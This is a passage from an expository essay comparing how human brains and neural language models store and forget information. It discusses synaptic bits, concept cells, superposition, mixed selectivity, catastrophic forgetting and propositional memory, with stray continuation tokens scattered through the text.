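In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with a different method and found 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. However, *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites a few experiments in which synapses seemed to switch between only two states, which would be one bit.

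The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse is more like the precision of a weight than the figure of 3.6 bits stored per parameter. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, but the networks of Morris and colleagues stored only about 3.5 bits in each one. We don't know what fraction of a synapse's 4.7 bits holds anything a person could retrieve. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from a synapse and what a network of neurons can store and recover. The wiring between neurons also holds information that synaptic strength doesn't capture. *Cellular computation and cognition* calculates that if each of 10 billion cortical neurons could make or break connections with 10 others, this alone would provide 100 billion bits.

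Landauer's estimate covers memories that people can retrieve, but it measures what they typically learn in a lifetime, not the most they could learn. It also omits skills such as riding a bicycle. The network figures are maximums for models trained only on random data, repeated hundreds of times. These figures therefore don't show that a model with 8 billion parameters can remember 16 times as much as a person.

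The two estimates for human memory also differ by a factor of at least 47,000. Landauer's is a billion bits, while Merkle's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, at 4.7 bits each, gives at least 4.7 × 10¹³ bits. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs. With that much capacity, the brain would have less need than a network to store unrelated memories in the same connections, though it may still do so.

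### What each discards

A language model has to discard nearly everything specific in its training text. Even at the highest rate in the table, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens can keep only about one bit per 500 tokens.

Networks lose rare facts first. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model cannot work out an isolated fact from other knowledge. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, storing the correct year takes about 9 bits, however good the network's design.

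Junk text in the training data can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced the loss to a factor of two.

People tend to lose details and keep the gist. In the 1910s, Frederic Bartlett had British students read a Native American story and retell it several times. The retellings became shorter and more conventional, and canoes turned into boats. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct the details from an outline and from what they already know. Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people listen to lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", that left out the theme word, in this case "sleep". Participants recalled hearing the theme word for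 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another. Long after a psychology course, students also remember its concepts better than the names of the researchers.

Language models make errors similar to those of human memory when they fill in a plausible detail they never learned, such as the name of a challenge in a contest they have barely heard of. But retrieving a human memory can alter it (Alcorn and Thompson, 2010, *Inf1-CG Memory 3*), whereas answering a question leaves a network's weights unchanged.

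### Compression and detail in categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how people and more than 40 language models trade compression against detail. The human data came from classic studies in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a bat. For the models, the researchers divided the items' activation vectors into groups with k-means, a standard method for finding clusters. They scored each grouping by

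L = complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With eight items, two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit, and eight groups of one have a complexity of 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The constant β, which they set to 1, balances the two.

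The models' groups matched human categories far better than chance, but always had lower L than the human categories. The models also captured typicality poorly. In most of them, the similarity between an item's embedding and its category's embedding correlated below 0.2 with people's typicality ratings. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning.

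The conclusion about efficiency is weaker than it looks, because k-means chooses groups that keep distortion low, as measured by distances between the model's own vectors. Human categories would have to follow the geometry of those vectors very closely to score as well. People may also classify by properties that the vectors barely reflect, as when they exclude bats from birds. A fairer test would also derive groups from people's similarity judgements and compare those with the named categories. The typicality result does not have this problem, but a low cosine does not show that a model lacks the information, since other directions might carry it.

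Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, give a more favourable account of compression. They compared how much information a model's activations carry about the input text with how much they carry about the text that follows. An ideally compressed model would keep only the input information that helps with prediction. During the training of OLMo2 7B, the activations first gained information and then lost some that didn't help with prediction. Across six families of models, those closer to the ideal did better on benchmarks. Shani and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between L and performance on a benchmark of general knowledge. The two results are compatible because the measures differ. A model may benefit from discarding information that doesn't help it predict text without benefiting from grouping nouns tightly. However, Conklin and colleagues mostly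 measured information about single tokens, so we can infer little about whole propositions from their results.

### Overlapping codes in the brain

The best evidence for separate units in human memory comes from people with severe epilepsy, who sometimes have electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported single neurons in and around the hippocampus that responded to very different pictures of the same person. One neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name. Researchers call these neurons concept cells.

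Each concept cell responds to more than one concept. Patients saw only about a hundred pictures, so researchers would have been very unlikely to find the cell for Halle Berry if there were only one among hundreds of millions. Quian Quiroga and colleagues later estimated that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things that a person can recognise, and that many cells respond to each thing. A neuron corresponds to one entry in an activation vector, not to a direction, so a pattern across many cells could have a single content even if no individual cell does.

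This resembles superposition, because many concepts share the same cells and few are active at once. But in human memory the overlap may record associations between concepts, whereas in the toy models overlap between unrelated features saves space but causes interference. Concept cells often respond to related things, such as two actresses from the same television series. In 2015 Ison and colleagues showed patients pictures of a familiar person at a landmark. Some neurons that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark as well, often after a single presentation.

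Other neurons respond to combinations of properties, which researchers call mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many neurons responded to a particular picture in a particular position, and their response was not the sum of separate responses to the picture and the position. With such cells, a later neuron can pick out combinations that separate units for each attribute cannot distinguish, like the black circles and white triangles in Thorpe's codes.

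Mixed selectivity and superposition both make single neurons hard to label, but superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions, while mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over more. In the monkeys, the number of dimensions fell when they made mistakes, which suggests that the extra dimensions helped them with the task.

The hippocampus also seems to use extra cells to keep similar memories apart, a process called pattern separation. Someone who parks in the same car park every day has to remember today's space without confusing it with yesterday's. Signals from the cortex enter the hippocampus through the dentate gyrus, which has several times as many neurons as the area that feeds it, and very few of them fire at once. If each memory used a random 10% of the cells, a tenth of the cells in today's memory would also be in yesterday's, compared with a hundredth if each used 1%.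 Similar days produce similar inputs, so the real overlap should be larger, but sparse activity in a larger population still reduces it. Most of the direct evidence for pattern separation comes from rodents.

### Adding new memories

Networks can lose old knowledge very quickly when they learn something new. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, and then trained it only to add two. Within a few rounds of the new training, it had lost most of what it had learned about adding one. They compared similar simulations with an older experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs and then learned new partners for the same first words. The people could still recall about half of the first list, while the network lost it almost completely.

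Training a neural network on new data can make it lose what it learned earlier, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current data, and nothing preserves the network's performance on data that is no longer present. Similarly, adding an entry to an associative memory disturbs every old fact whose key overlaps with the new entry's key. Language models are affected too, though less drastically. Li cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models recalled fewer facts after successive stages of fine-tuning.

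McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain uses two learning systems to keep new learning from disrupting old knowledge. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly, with little overlap between them, and the cortex learns slowly as the hippocampus replays them among other memories. They illustrated the idea with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, including that birds can fly. Training it on penguins alone disrupted what it had learned about other animals. It learned about penguins more slowly when they mixed the new facts with the old ones, but it retained its earlier learning.

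This theory could explain why, in amnesia, damage to the hippocampus often impairs recent memories more than old ones, since the cortex would already have learned the old ones. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* offers another explanation, attributing both this pattern and the avoidance of catastrophic forgetting to the growth and removal of synapses. However, the cortex sometimes learns quickly. In experiments by Tse and colleagues, rats that already knew where to find several flavours of food learned new locations in a single session, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember those locations.

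A language model's prompt serves some of the same functions as the hippocampus. The model can use a new fact in the prompt immediately, without changing its weights, and tags can keep the fact separate from similar ones. But the model loses the fact when the text is removed, unless someone has trained the model on it.

Time also affects storage less in networks than in human memory. *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) describes how human memory for a list falls quickly at first and then levels off. A network's stored information stays the same over time if the network isn't trained further.

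### Whether people store propositions separately

Both people and networks compress what they store. People keep the gist and rebuild the details, and even their concept cells are shared between items. Networks can also memorise individual items when they have enough capacity. In experiments by Morris and colleagues on ordinary text, models began to generalise only once the data exceeded their capacity, perhaps because they then had to share information between items. The evidence does support a difference in learning. The brain seems to have a system for adding new memories with little overlap, while ordinary training changes weights that old knowledge also uses.

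Human memory need not store each proposition in its own unit. Some of the best evidence that propositions matter in human memory comes from reaction times. In 1978 Ratcliff and McKoon had people study sentences such as "The mausoleum that enshrined the czar overlooked the square", then decide whether single words had appeared in them. People recognised "square" faster just after "mausoleum" than just after "czar", although "czar" is closer to it in the sentence. "Mausoleum" and "square" belong to the same proposition, that the mausoleum overlooked the square. A separate node for each proposition, as in a semantic network, would explain this, but so would links that bind the parts of a proposition together without an extra node.

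Other experiments suggest that people merge propositions. Bransford and Franks (1971) read people sentences that each described part of a scene, such as that the ants were in the kitchen or that they ate the jelly. Later, people were most confident that they had heard a sentence describing the whole scene, although they had never heard it. They remembered the content but not which propositions had been in the same sentence.

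After the training by Ison and colleagues, a concept cell could respond to both a person and a landmark, but its response does not show whether the person visited the landmark, lives near it or dislikes it. No recordings have shown that each proposition a person believes has its own neuron or pattern of neurons.

Memories that share neurons can still be separable. Abdou and colleagues (2018) trained mice to fear two different tones, so that the two memories shared many cells. They then used light to weaken the synapses that carried signals about one tone. The mice stopped fearing that tone but still feared the other. Henry's case is similar, since he forgot only where his keys were. Ramsey and colleagues doubted that a network with shared weights could lose a single memory in this way. However, the researchers could target one memory in the mice because each tone has its own incoming connections.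 Two beliefs about the same person, such as where Greg lives and where he works, may not have separate connections of this kind.
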